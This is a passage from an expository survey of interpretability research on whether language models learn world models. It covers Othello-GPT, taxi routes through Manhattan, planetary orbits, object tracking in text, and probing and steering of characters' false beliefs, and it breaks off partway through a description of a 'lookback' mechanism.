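Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that does not depend on probes. They trained seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters, on Othello moves. After training on the full set of random games, every model ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3 to 6%. Earlier training on ordinary language gave no clear advantage and often made the results worse.

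To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard recorded two models' activations for the same positions and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. In one version of the method, they found the map without using information about which activations came from the same position. Across seven pairs of models, the cosine similarity after mapping ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence that the models represent the board than the earlier probes provided.

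That is doubtful, because the method compares the models with each other and not with the board.

Two models may have similar activations because both encode the latest moves or the stage of the game. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games their top move was illegal 27 to 38% of the time. Their similarity was still between 0.73 and 0.97, so high similarity does not require an accurate representation of the board.

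Their examples from the two best models bear more directly on the board's layout. In these, the square whose vector was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. But neighbouring squares probably become playable at similar points in a game. Co-occurrence could therefore explain this result, as it could for neighbouring cities, so the edits to Othello-GPT remain the better evidence.

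### Many local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. In 2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda investigated how it does this. Mitchell describes one of the neurons they found. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 have discs on them, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. The four squares lie in a line, so the rule fits a move in which discs on A4 and D4 enclose the two between them. It fails if D4 is empty, for example, because A4 must then have been legal for some other reason.

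The students found many rules of this kind, each for a small part of the board. Some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. The students conjectured that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb, rather than a compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the latest move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of the rules pick out patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed diagonally by one of "their" discs and one of "mine". The model still predicted legal moves accurately when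 the researchers replaced the neurons with the output of the trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern. On the 48 squares away from the centre, this cut a move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the cases where a different pattern did. The neurons have the specific effect that their rules predict, but the model usually still predicted the move without them, so it must have other ways of doing so. Singh and colleagues also cite work on components that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow such rules. The bag of heuristics thus describes part of the network well, but it is still a conjecture that it describes the rest.

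### Does a bag of heuristics rule out a world model?

For Mitchell, a world model must capture something causal and abstract, rather than a large set of statistical associations, and must be easy to use for the task. The edits show that Othello-GPT's board is causal and relevant to the task. But if the students are right, the model is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles to circles. Its rules are specific to this board and wouldn't help on a 10-by-10 board. Mitchell suspects that LLMs also rely on huge collections of such rules, which can look like a world model until a situation is new enough. People may have to form more general models because their memory is limited.

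For much of the game, the local rules in Othello-GPT seem to build and use a representation of the board. Rules in the earlier layers help to determine whose disc is on each square, and rules in layers 5 and 6 use this to find the legal moves. This is why editing the representation of one square changes the predicted moves in the right way, even when no legal game could produce the resulting board. Local rules would be an alternative to a represented board only if they led straight from the list of moves to the prediction.

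From about move 30, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. The model still uses the board late in the game, since editing its board representation there left only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits. But the probes become less accurate towards the end. Either an exact board is less necessary by then, or the model uses simpler cues because it computes the board less reliably.

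Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability of the model playing an illegal move rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The much lower figure of 0.01% counts only the most probable move, averaged over whole games. They also fed the model illegal moves and used linear probes on its activations to detect whether a move was illegal and which rule it broke. They did not test whether the model uses this information.

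The version trained on championship games comes closer to lacking a proper model of the board. Cao and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found it may predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games became invalid. The version trained on random games did not fail in this way. Two networks of the same design can therefore differ in how much they rely on a board, depending on their training data.

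Othello-GPT's design also limits how it can compute the board. A person would update the board after each move, but the network cannot repeat a step any number of times. When it processes a move, each layer can use only what the layers below have computed for earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that sixty updates in a row would therefore take about sixty layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out many flips in parallel, and it could plausibly do this with a large set of rules that correct each other.

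This doesn't answer Mitchell's point about new situations. The rule for flipping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned it separately for many places. Researchers could test this without a larger board by removing from the training data every game with a capture along a certain diagonal in one corner, then checking whether the model flips discs correctly there. It should succeed if it has learned a general rule from the other corners, and fail if it has only local rules.

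### From one game to language

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to represent a changing situation that its input never describes, and use that representation to make its predictions. This refutes the view that such training can produce only associations between tokens. Later work on chess reached similar conclusions. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a paper on games of chance such as poker, cites a study in which researchers read the pieces on the board from a chess model's activations and shifted its predicted moves by editing those activations.

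The Othello results don't settle whether LLMs do the same with ordinary text. In Othello, the moves determine the board completely and the rules have no exceptions, while texts leave most things out and contain mistakes. Othello-GPT could also use all 25 million of its parameters for a single task, and it needed a lot of data. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained on 2 million random games still chose an illegal move 8 to 17% of the time. Few situations that people write about have that many clean examples.

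Ordinary text may be more like the championship games than the random ones. In the same experiments, models without earlier language training had error rates of 4 to 6% after training on roughly 110,000 championship games, but 14 to 21% after 200,000 random games. Each model was tested on new games of the kind it was trained on, and championship games are easier to predict because human players repeat openings and avoid bad moves. A model can therefore predict them fairly well even if it represents the board poorly. If text is similarly repetitive, an LLM's good predictions about familiar situations are weak evidence that it represents them accurately.

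Researchers looking for such representations in an LLM also have to guess their form. Researchers studying Othello had the rules and a complete record of the board, but still began with the wrong labels. It is much less clear which labels to try for a novel or a news report.

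## The streets of Manhattan

Researchers found a board in Othello-GPT's activations and, by editing it, showed that the model uses it. Others have inferred from a model's mistakes that it has no world model. In the best-known example, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models' turns were almost always legal, but their routes implied an impossible street map. Two years later, another team found an accurate map inside one of these models.

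### Learning from directions

The data came from real taxi rides and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E", followed by a token for the end of the ride. The start and destination are only labels, so the input doesn't include an intersection's location or the streets that meet there.

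Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths (as if traffic had varied), and random walks. Given new pairs of start and destination, the models produced legal routes 96 to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99% of cases.

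Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal much later.

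The researchers therefore used an algorithm to fit a street map to 6,400 routes sampled from the random-walk model. The algorithm kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when no real one could fit the directions. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the model's map.

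### Two routes to one corner

Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, while another with the same destination goes east and then north. If both arrive at the same corner, they have the same options from there, and any legal continuation of one route is a legal continuation of the other. More generally, let q(s) be the state that a sequence s leads to, here the current corner and the destination, and let L(s) be the set of legal continuations. Then

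if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂).

The compression test checks whether a model follows this rule. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then compute the probability it gives each of their tokens after the second. The pair fails if any token has a probability of 1% or less. For example, the model might continue with "north, west" after the first route but give "west" almost no probability after the second, as if the routes had led to different corners. The score is roughly the share of pairs that pass.

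A companion test checks whether a model distinguishes routes that lead to different places. The random-walk model did so almost perfectly, with scores of 0.99 and 1.00, while the other two models scored between 0.20 and 0.37. But even the random-walk model passed the compression test only half the time.

The researchers also simulated detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones. The last four columns show the share of routes that were still valid:

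| Training routes | Compression score | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk model's figure at 75% fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn the model had ranked lowest. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had incoherent world models, and that this made them fragile when the task changed slightly.

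### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection. To locate the taxi on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

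A street map must also contain the connections between places. The researchers added the direction that represents one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a move such as "north" and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, linear probes predicted where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi did not make. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

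To find out whether the model uses its represented position, Beckmann and colleagues moved it. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X,

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two intersections. If the model uses this information, it should choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the directions of random intersections.

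The model also needs to choose among the legal moves. The researchers found a plane in its activation space where the angle corresponds to the compass direction of the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set this angle, the taxi headed in the direction they chose. Removing the plane reduced the share of destinations 18 to 32 moves away that the model reached from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The model evidently represents the streets and the direction to the goal separately enough that one can be disrupted without the other.

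### Overlapping intersections

The model has 4,516 intersection directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other. Storing more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap, is called superposition. Most of the directions' variation lies in only 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, a cosine similarity of about 0.67.

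Any signal for the true intersection therefore also produces a weaker reading for its neighbours. If the true intersection has a signal of 500, a typical nearest neighbour reads about 335. Other activity in the same dimensions, which Beckmann and colleagues call noise, would have to make up the difference of 165 before the wrong intersection had the higher reading. If the true signal falls to 244, the median in one common type of failure, the difference is only about 80.

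Many such mistakes do no harm. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one. The model also uses its record of earlier positions to work out the current one, which can correct the mistake a move later. But if the signal is weak enough, the model can mistake the taxi's location for an intersection with different streets, and may then choose a turn that does not exist where the taxi is.

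This happens mostly in situations that are rare in training. The random-walk training routes began a median of 9 moves from the destination, while the routes used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 still to go made up only 0.1% of states on ordinary routes and 5.4% on the longer test routes, but they accounted for 57% of the cases where a test route left the street map. Forced detours have a similar effect because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination along improbable routes.

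The researchers tested this explanation by causing and repairing the errors. Weakening the position signal and adding noise made the model choose illegal moves in states where it had chosen legal ones. Removing the noise just before an error cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Strengthening the position signal after every move raised the share of test routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of routes with the harder detours that the model completed from 63.1% to 71.9%.

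The researchers supply the taxi's true position for these edits. The edits show that the rest of the network can use a clear position signal, but not that the model could have recovered that signal by itself. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so a weak signal is not the only problem.

### What a failed test shows

Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In all 146 pairs, the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct corner, and the errors arose later, in the continuations. This conflicts with the original interpretation of the failures, that the model had treated one corner as two.

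A pair fails if even one token in 30 continuations is improbable. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, 30 continuations of 80 moves would all pass only about 9% of the time. To test the effect of distance, the researchers kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away. It fell to 0.167 when the destination was at least 61 moves away, although both routes still indicated the correct corner in nearly every case. The activations after two routes may differ in other ways, but a low score does not mean that the model has failed to recognise the corner.

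The same goes for the reconstructed map. To stay on real streets, a model needs to represent them, keep track of the taxi and pick a move that fits both. A fault in any of these can produce an illegal turn, and the turn alone isn't enough to identify the fault. The control with random errors ruled out only random errors as the explanation. A model that confuses one corner with another makes systematic errors, and an algorithm that assumes the model's directions are correct has to add nonexistent streets to fit them. So failures in behaviour do not show that a representation is missing.

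The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the street map if it can generate all legal routes and no others. By that standard, the random-walk model fails regardless of what its activations contain. Their practical conclusion also holds even if its activations encode an accurate map, because the model is unreliable on routes unlike those in its training data, such as detours.

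For the models trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence largely supports the original conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues reliably identified only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other, and their street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time. In the same models, Vafa and colleagues' probes had located the taxi over 90% of the time. Those probes learned their own directions instead of using averages, and busy intersections probably had more weight in their results, so the models may represent some places well or in a form that averages miss. As with Othello-GPT, training on random sequences produced a much better model of the world than training on purposeful ones.

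The training task matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a model so that its current activations and the next token are enough to predict its next activations. This encourages the activations to summarise everything relevant about the route so far. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models trained on random walks, one with this extra task and one without. The street probes were right 94.8% of the time with it and 81.9% without, but the share of test routes without an illegal turn barely differed (97.3% and 96.7%). A model that represents the streets more accurately evidently need not make fewer illegal turns. The large model's street probes also scored higher than those of the small model without the extra task, yet the large model had a smaller share of routes without an illegal turn than either small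 model.

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can make it learn streets that don't exist. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to also predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. Their remedy ties each prediction to the model's activations when it reaches that later step.

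The original study also applied the compression test to LLMs, using puzzles about how three people are seated. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of 0.21, and none of the eight LLMs scored above 0.53. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), two of whom worked on the taxi study, cite it in *Large Language Models* when they call the evidence for world models in LLMs "at best mixed". The reply to the taxi study does not show that GPT-4 represents the seating correctly, but it does show that a low compression score alone cannot establish whether it does.

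### Planetary orbits

A model may also represent something well enough for one task but fail to apply that representation to another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary motion. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses as well as the motion of cannonballs and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa says that both men's models worked well on one task, but Newton's ideas generalised to new ones.

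The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, on the positions of the planets and their sun. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, whose size is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

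Next, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 systems to predict the size of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers gave another predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law. They concluded that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb for different data instead of one law.

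The comparison is not entirely fair, because the transformer received only positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit if the sun is much heavier, so the positions may contain little information about that mass, which the force formula includes. But the force always points towards the sun, whatever the masses. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, fine-tuned similar models on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the direction of the predicted force separately. Its average cosine similarity with the true direction was only 0.337. These models had trained on far fewer orbits than the original one, but missing information about mass cannot explain such a low score.

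Christou and colleagues gave positions relative to the Sun and added a training task about how the activations change over time. The similarity rose to 0.544, though this figure comes from a single training run. In a separate experiment, they also trained models to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, this cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in squared units of the Earth's distance from the Sun.

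### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the data was tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for two distant ones, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the published model's token vectors and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, which turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud. A model that represents distances this badly can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

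They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

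The physics helps to explain this. For short time steps, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A model that has only the last two positions therefore needs something like the acceleration. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, and in these experiments that gave more accurate predictions. A test for Newton's forces would count against such a model even though it represents the orbit well in Kepler's terms.

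Liu and colleagues used a simpler task than the original study, in which the strength of the sun's gravity never changed, so the planet's current position completely determines its acceleration. A probe could therefore recover part of the acceleration from the coordinates alone, which makes the 0.9 weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes to identify both kinds of model. Fine-tuning the two-position model on a few known forces would show whether it can apply what it represents to a new task, which the original model failed to do.

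## Objects and characters in stories

Othello-GPT and the taxi models each learned about one artificial world, but LLMs learn from text about countless situations. Such text leaves most consequences unstated. For example, "You pick up the key" can imply that the chest that held the key is now empty. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models track such changes. Their results are the main evidence Bowman cites for the entry on objects in stories.

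### Beakers and text adventures

The researchers used BART and T5, two models that had learned from ordinary text such as news, books and web pages. Both process the whole input before they produce a continuation, so the activations for a word near the beginning can reflect what happens later. The researchers fine-tuned the models on one of two datasets:

- The Alchemy texts are short laboratory protocols. Each begins with the contents of every beaker, as in "the first beaker has 2 green", and goes on with instructions to drain, pour or mix. The model learns to write the next instruction.
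- The TextWorld texts are adventure games. Each begins with a description of a room, followed by the player's actions and the game's responses. The model learns to write both.

Linear probes then judged statements such as "the chest is open" from the activations for the words that mention the chest. In Alchemy, the probes used only the activations for a beaker's initial description, whose words give the old contents. A statement could be true, false or, in TextWorld, unknown, because the player may not have explored everything yet. The table shows how often the probes got every statement right about an object (or a pair of objects) and about a whole situation:

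| | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ordinary text and fine-tuning | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
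| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The probe's 96.9% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because guessing the most frequent state is already right for 81.8% of objects. In TextWorld, the probe closes 83% of the gap between the better of the two guesses and perfect accuracy, but in Alchemy it closes only about a third. It also rarely gets a whole Alchemy situation right.

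A network trained only on the protocols or the games did no better on single objects than the best simple guess, while T5 did nearly as well without fine-tuning as with it. Most of the ability to track objects therefore came from training on ordinary text. The Othello and taxi experiments could not show this, because those models learned about their worlds from huge numbers of clean examples.

In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was mostly in the activations for that beaker's own description. Probes that used another beaker's description were barely more accurate than guessing the most frequent state (32.4%). In TextWorld, probes that used the activations for a different, randomly chosen object were almost as accurate as those that used the right one (93.2% versus 94.6% for T5 on a smaller set of objects), so the models do not seem to keep the information about each TextWorld object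 cleanly separate.

### Emptying a beaker

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of protocols that began with the same beakers. One ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker completely, the other with an instruction to drain the second. The researchers ran the model on both protocols and copied the activations for the second beaker's description from one run into the other. No actual text had produced this mixture. If the activations represent what the beakers contain, the model should continue as though both were empty, and give no instruction to pour from either. The table shows how often T5's next instruction made sense for each situation:

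| Activations | First beaker empty | Second beaker empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained in the text | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker drained in the text | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

For the second beaker, the edit worked nearly as well as a written instruction to drain it (84.5% versus 87.2%). The edit worked less well in BART (64.8% versus 87.7%).

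However, the copied activations came from a protocol that said to drain the beaker, so they may encode "already drained" instead of an amount of liquid. That would be enough to stop the model from using the beaker again. One could check this by adding a step that pours two units into the edited beaker and testing whether the model then treats it as containing exactly two.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tests models on the same Alchemy data by their predictions instead of with probes, and reports results contrary to those of Li and colleagues. Adding the true contents of the beakers to the training text improved the models' predictions of both the contents and the text. If training on the instructions alone had taught the models to track the beakers well, the extra information should have helped less.

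### The world or somebody's beliefs

Bowman counts these results as evidence that language models represent the world. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, who helped run the experiment, uses it to support a different claim, treating the state of the objects as the beliefs of the agent who observes and acts in the text. The paper also says that the edited models never poured from a beaker that the edit had emptied. That is too strong, because about 15% of T5's continuations and 35% of BART's did not fit an empty second beaker.

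In TextWorld, the probes distinguished facts known to be false from facts not yet specified, which favours Andreas's reading. A door in the game is either locked or not, so "unknown" describes what someone who has followed the text so far could know, not the door itself. Li and colleagues therefore call the probes' target an "information state", meaning the set of situations compatible with the text.

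But the design does not show whose knowledge this is. It could be the player's or any reader's, because they have the same information and neither is ever wrong. In Alchemy, the text determines every fact, so there is not even a difference between what is known and what is true. The results support a more modest reading than Bowman's or Andreas's, that the models represent what the text has established about its objects. Testing whether a model represents a particular person's beliefs requires a text in which that person is mistaken.

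### Negation, distractors and newer models

Models of that period also made errors that a reliable record of the situation would prevent. Andreas cites work by Lalchand Pandia and Allyson Ettinger and by Sebastian Schuster and Tal Linzen, who found that models had particular trouble with negation and with identifying what a phrase refers to when there are distractors. For example, "Ann doesn't own a dog" introduces no dog, so the next sentence can't be "It sleeps on her bed." A model that keeps a record for every noun would wrongly include a dog.

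More recently, *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a whole environment responds. Given an action in one of five text-based environments, including a simulated online shop called WebShop, the model had to predict the state that follows. With enough training, models coherently captured how the environments worked, and they improved predictably with more data and larger size. Using such a model to check actions also improved GPT-4o's results on WebShop by 5.5%.

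These gains depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. The taxi models' results likewise depended on how varied their training routes were. The gains are also behavioural, so they do not show how the models represent the objects.

### A story with a mistaken character

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can attribute beliefs to other people, an ability they call theory of mind. In one such story, the barista Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While Noor is busy, a coworker replaces it with almond milk. The story then continues in one of two ways:

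- Noor sees the swap. Noor believes that the pitcher contains almond milk, which is true.
- Noor does not see the swap. Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, which is false.

Almond milk replaces the oat milk in both versions. A model that tracks only the milk will answer "almond" both times, and one that always gives the original contents will answer "oat" both times. Only a model that combines the swap with what Noor saw will get both versions right, so results on one version alone are weak evidence that a model infers what Noor believes.

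*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the early debate over how robust LLMs' answers were. Michal Kosinski gave 11 models stories about moved objects and misleading labels, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in LLMs or the classic tasks do not measure it. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that models failed after changes to the stories that people would find trivial. For example, if the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn, so the label should no longer mislead them.

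Small and medium-sized open models still have difficulty with such stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 of them on 192 short passages. In each, a character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and someone else moves it to another, such as a basket, with or without the character present. The passage ends with an incomplete sentence like "John believes the book is in the". The score compares the model's probabilities for the two places:

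log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

The score should be positive if John was away and negative if he was present. The passages mention each place equally often, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model cannot succeed by always repeating the last one mentioned.

The character's presence had a statistically reliable effect on the scores of only 14 of the 41 models. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one passage. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers, so predicting text can produce this degree of sensitivity without post-training. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

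The strongest models of 2025 do much better. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated Susan Birch and Paul Bloom's test of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to let their own knowledge affect what they expect others to believe. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the true location, at every level of reasoning effort and in every condition. GPT-4o assigned the container matching the belief only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. Stronger models also scored higher on *OmniToM* (2026), a collection of theory-of-mind tests. On one of its measures for false-belief stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 89, while the open models Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B scored 48 and 51.

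Ullman's objection therefore applies more to 2023 models than to 2025 models. Researchers have looked at models' activations to find out how they arrive at such answers.

### Reading and steering Noor's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for separate representations of what is true in a story and what its main character believes. They added a statement about the milk to Noor's story and ran it through Mistral 7B, a small open model with post-training. For each attention head, they fitted one linear probe to predict whether the statement is true in the story and another to predict whether Noor takes it to be true:

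| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Many attention heads represented the facts of the story. Most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

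In the table, the two labels agree in half the cases, so a head that carries only the facts, or only whether Noor saw the swap, will predict Noor's belief correctly half the time. Even if a head carries both separately, a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Heads above 80% therefore seem to contain the combination of the two, as one would expect of a representation of Noor's belief. However, the margin is small, and the best of many heads will look somewhat better than it is.

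To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers picked the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs along the probes' directions. The size of each shift was a multiple of the activations' typical variation along that direction. The model then chose between two answers about the character's belief. The three scores are the percentages of stories for which it answered correctly on the true-belief version, on the false-belief version and on both. DeepSeek 7B is another small model with post-training.

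| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "true for the character but false in the story" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

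Without any edit, Mistral usually gave the facts of the story as the character's belief. Strengthening only the signal for the character's belief changed little, perhaps because the signal for the facts was much stronger. Editing along the direction that separates the character's belief from the facts doubled Mistral's score on false-belief stories.

A model that always gave the outdated state of affairs would get every false-belief version right and every true-belief version wrong, so the best measure is the score for both versions together. Mistral's score rose from 31 to 58, so the edit helped it tell the versions apart. DeepSeek's rose only from 37 to 38, less than with a random direction. The edit mainly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that characters are mistaken. The results show that both models use these directions when they answer, but only Mistral's are strong evidence that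 the edit improved belief tracking.

### The lookback mechanism

Zhu and colleagues found where some of the information is, but not how the model assembles it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in Llama 3 70B, a post-trained open model with 80 layers, using very simple stories. In one, Bob pours beer into an opaque bottle, and then Carla pours coffee into an opaque cup.

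If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee". For the same question about Bob, the right answer is "unknown", because the instructions say that a character has no belief about a container they haven't observed.

The model processes the story before the question, when nothing yet indicates which facts it will need. It appears to retrieve those facts later somewhat as a cloakroom attendant retrieves coats. The attendant attaches one half of a numbered ticket to the coat, gives the other half to the guest, and later finds the coat by matching the numbers. In Prakash and colleagues' terms, the coat is the payload, the half attached to it is the address, and the guest's half is the pointer.

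Attention heads match pointers to addresses. At each token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k for every earlier token. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where d is the number of dimensions of these vectors, and copies information mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. If the query contains the pointer and a key contains the matching address, the head retrieves the information stored at that key's token.

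For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are as follows:

1. The model tags the characters and objects by their order in the story. "Bob" and "bottle" get the tags "first character" and "first object", while "Carla" and "cup" get "second character" and "second object". These tags are in the activations for those words at layers 20 to 34.
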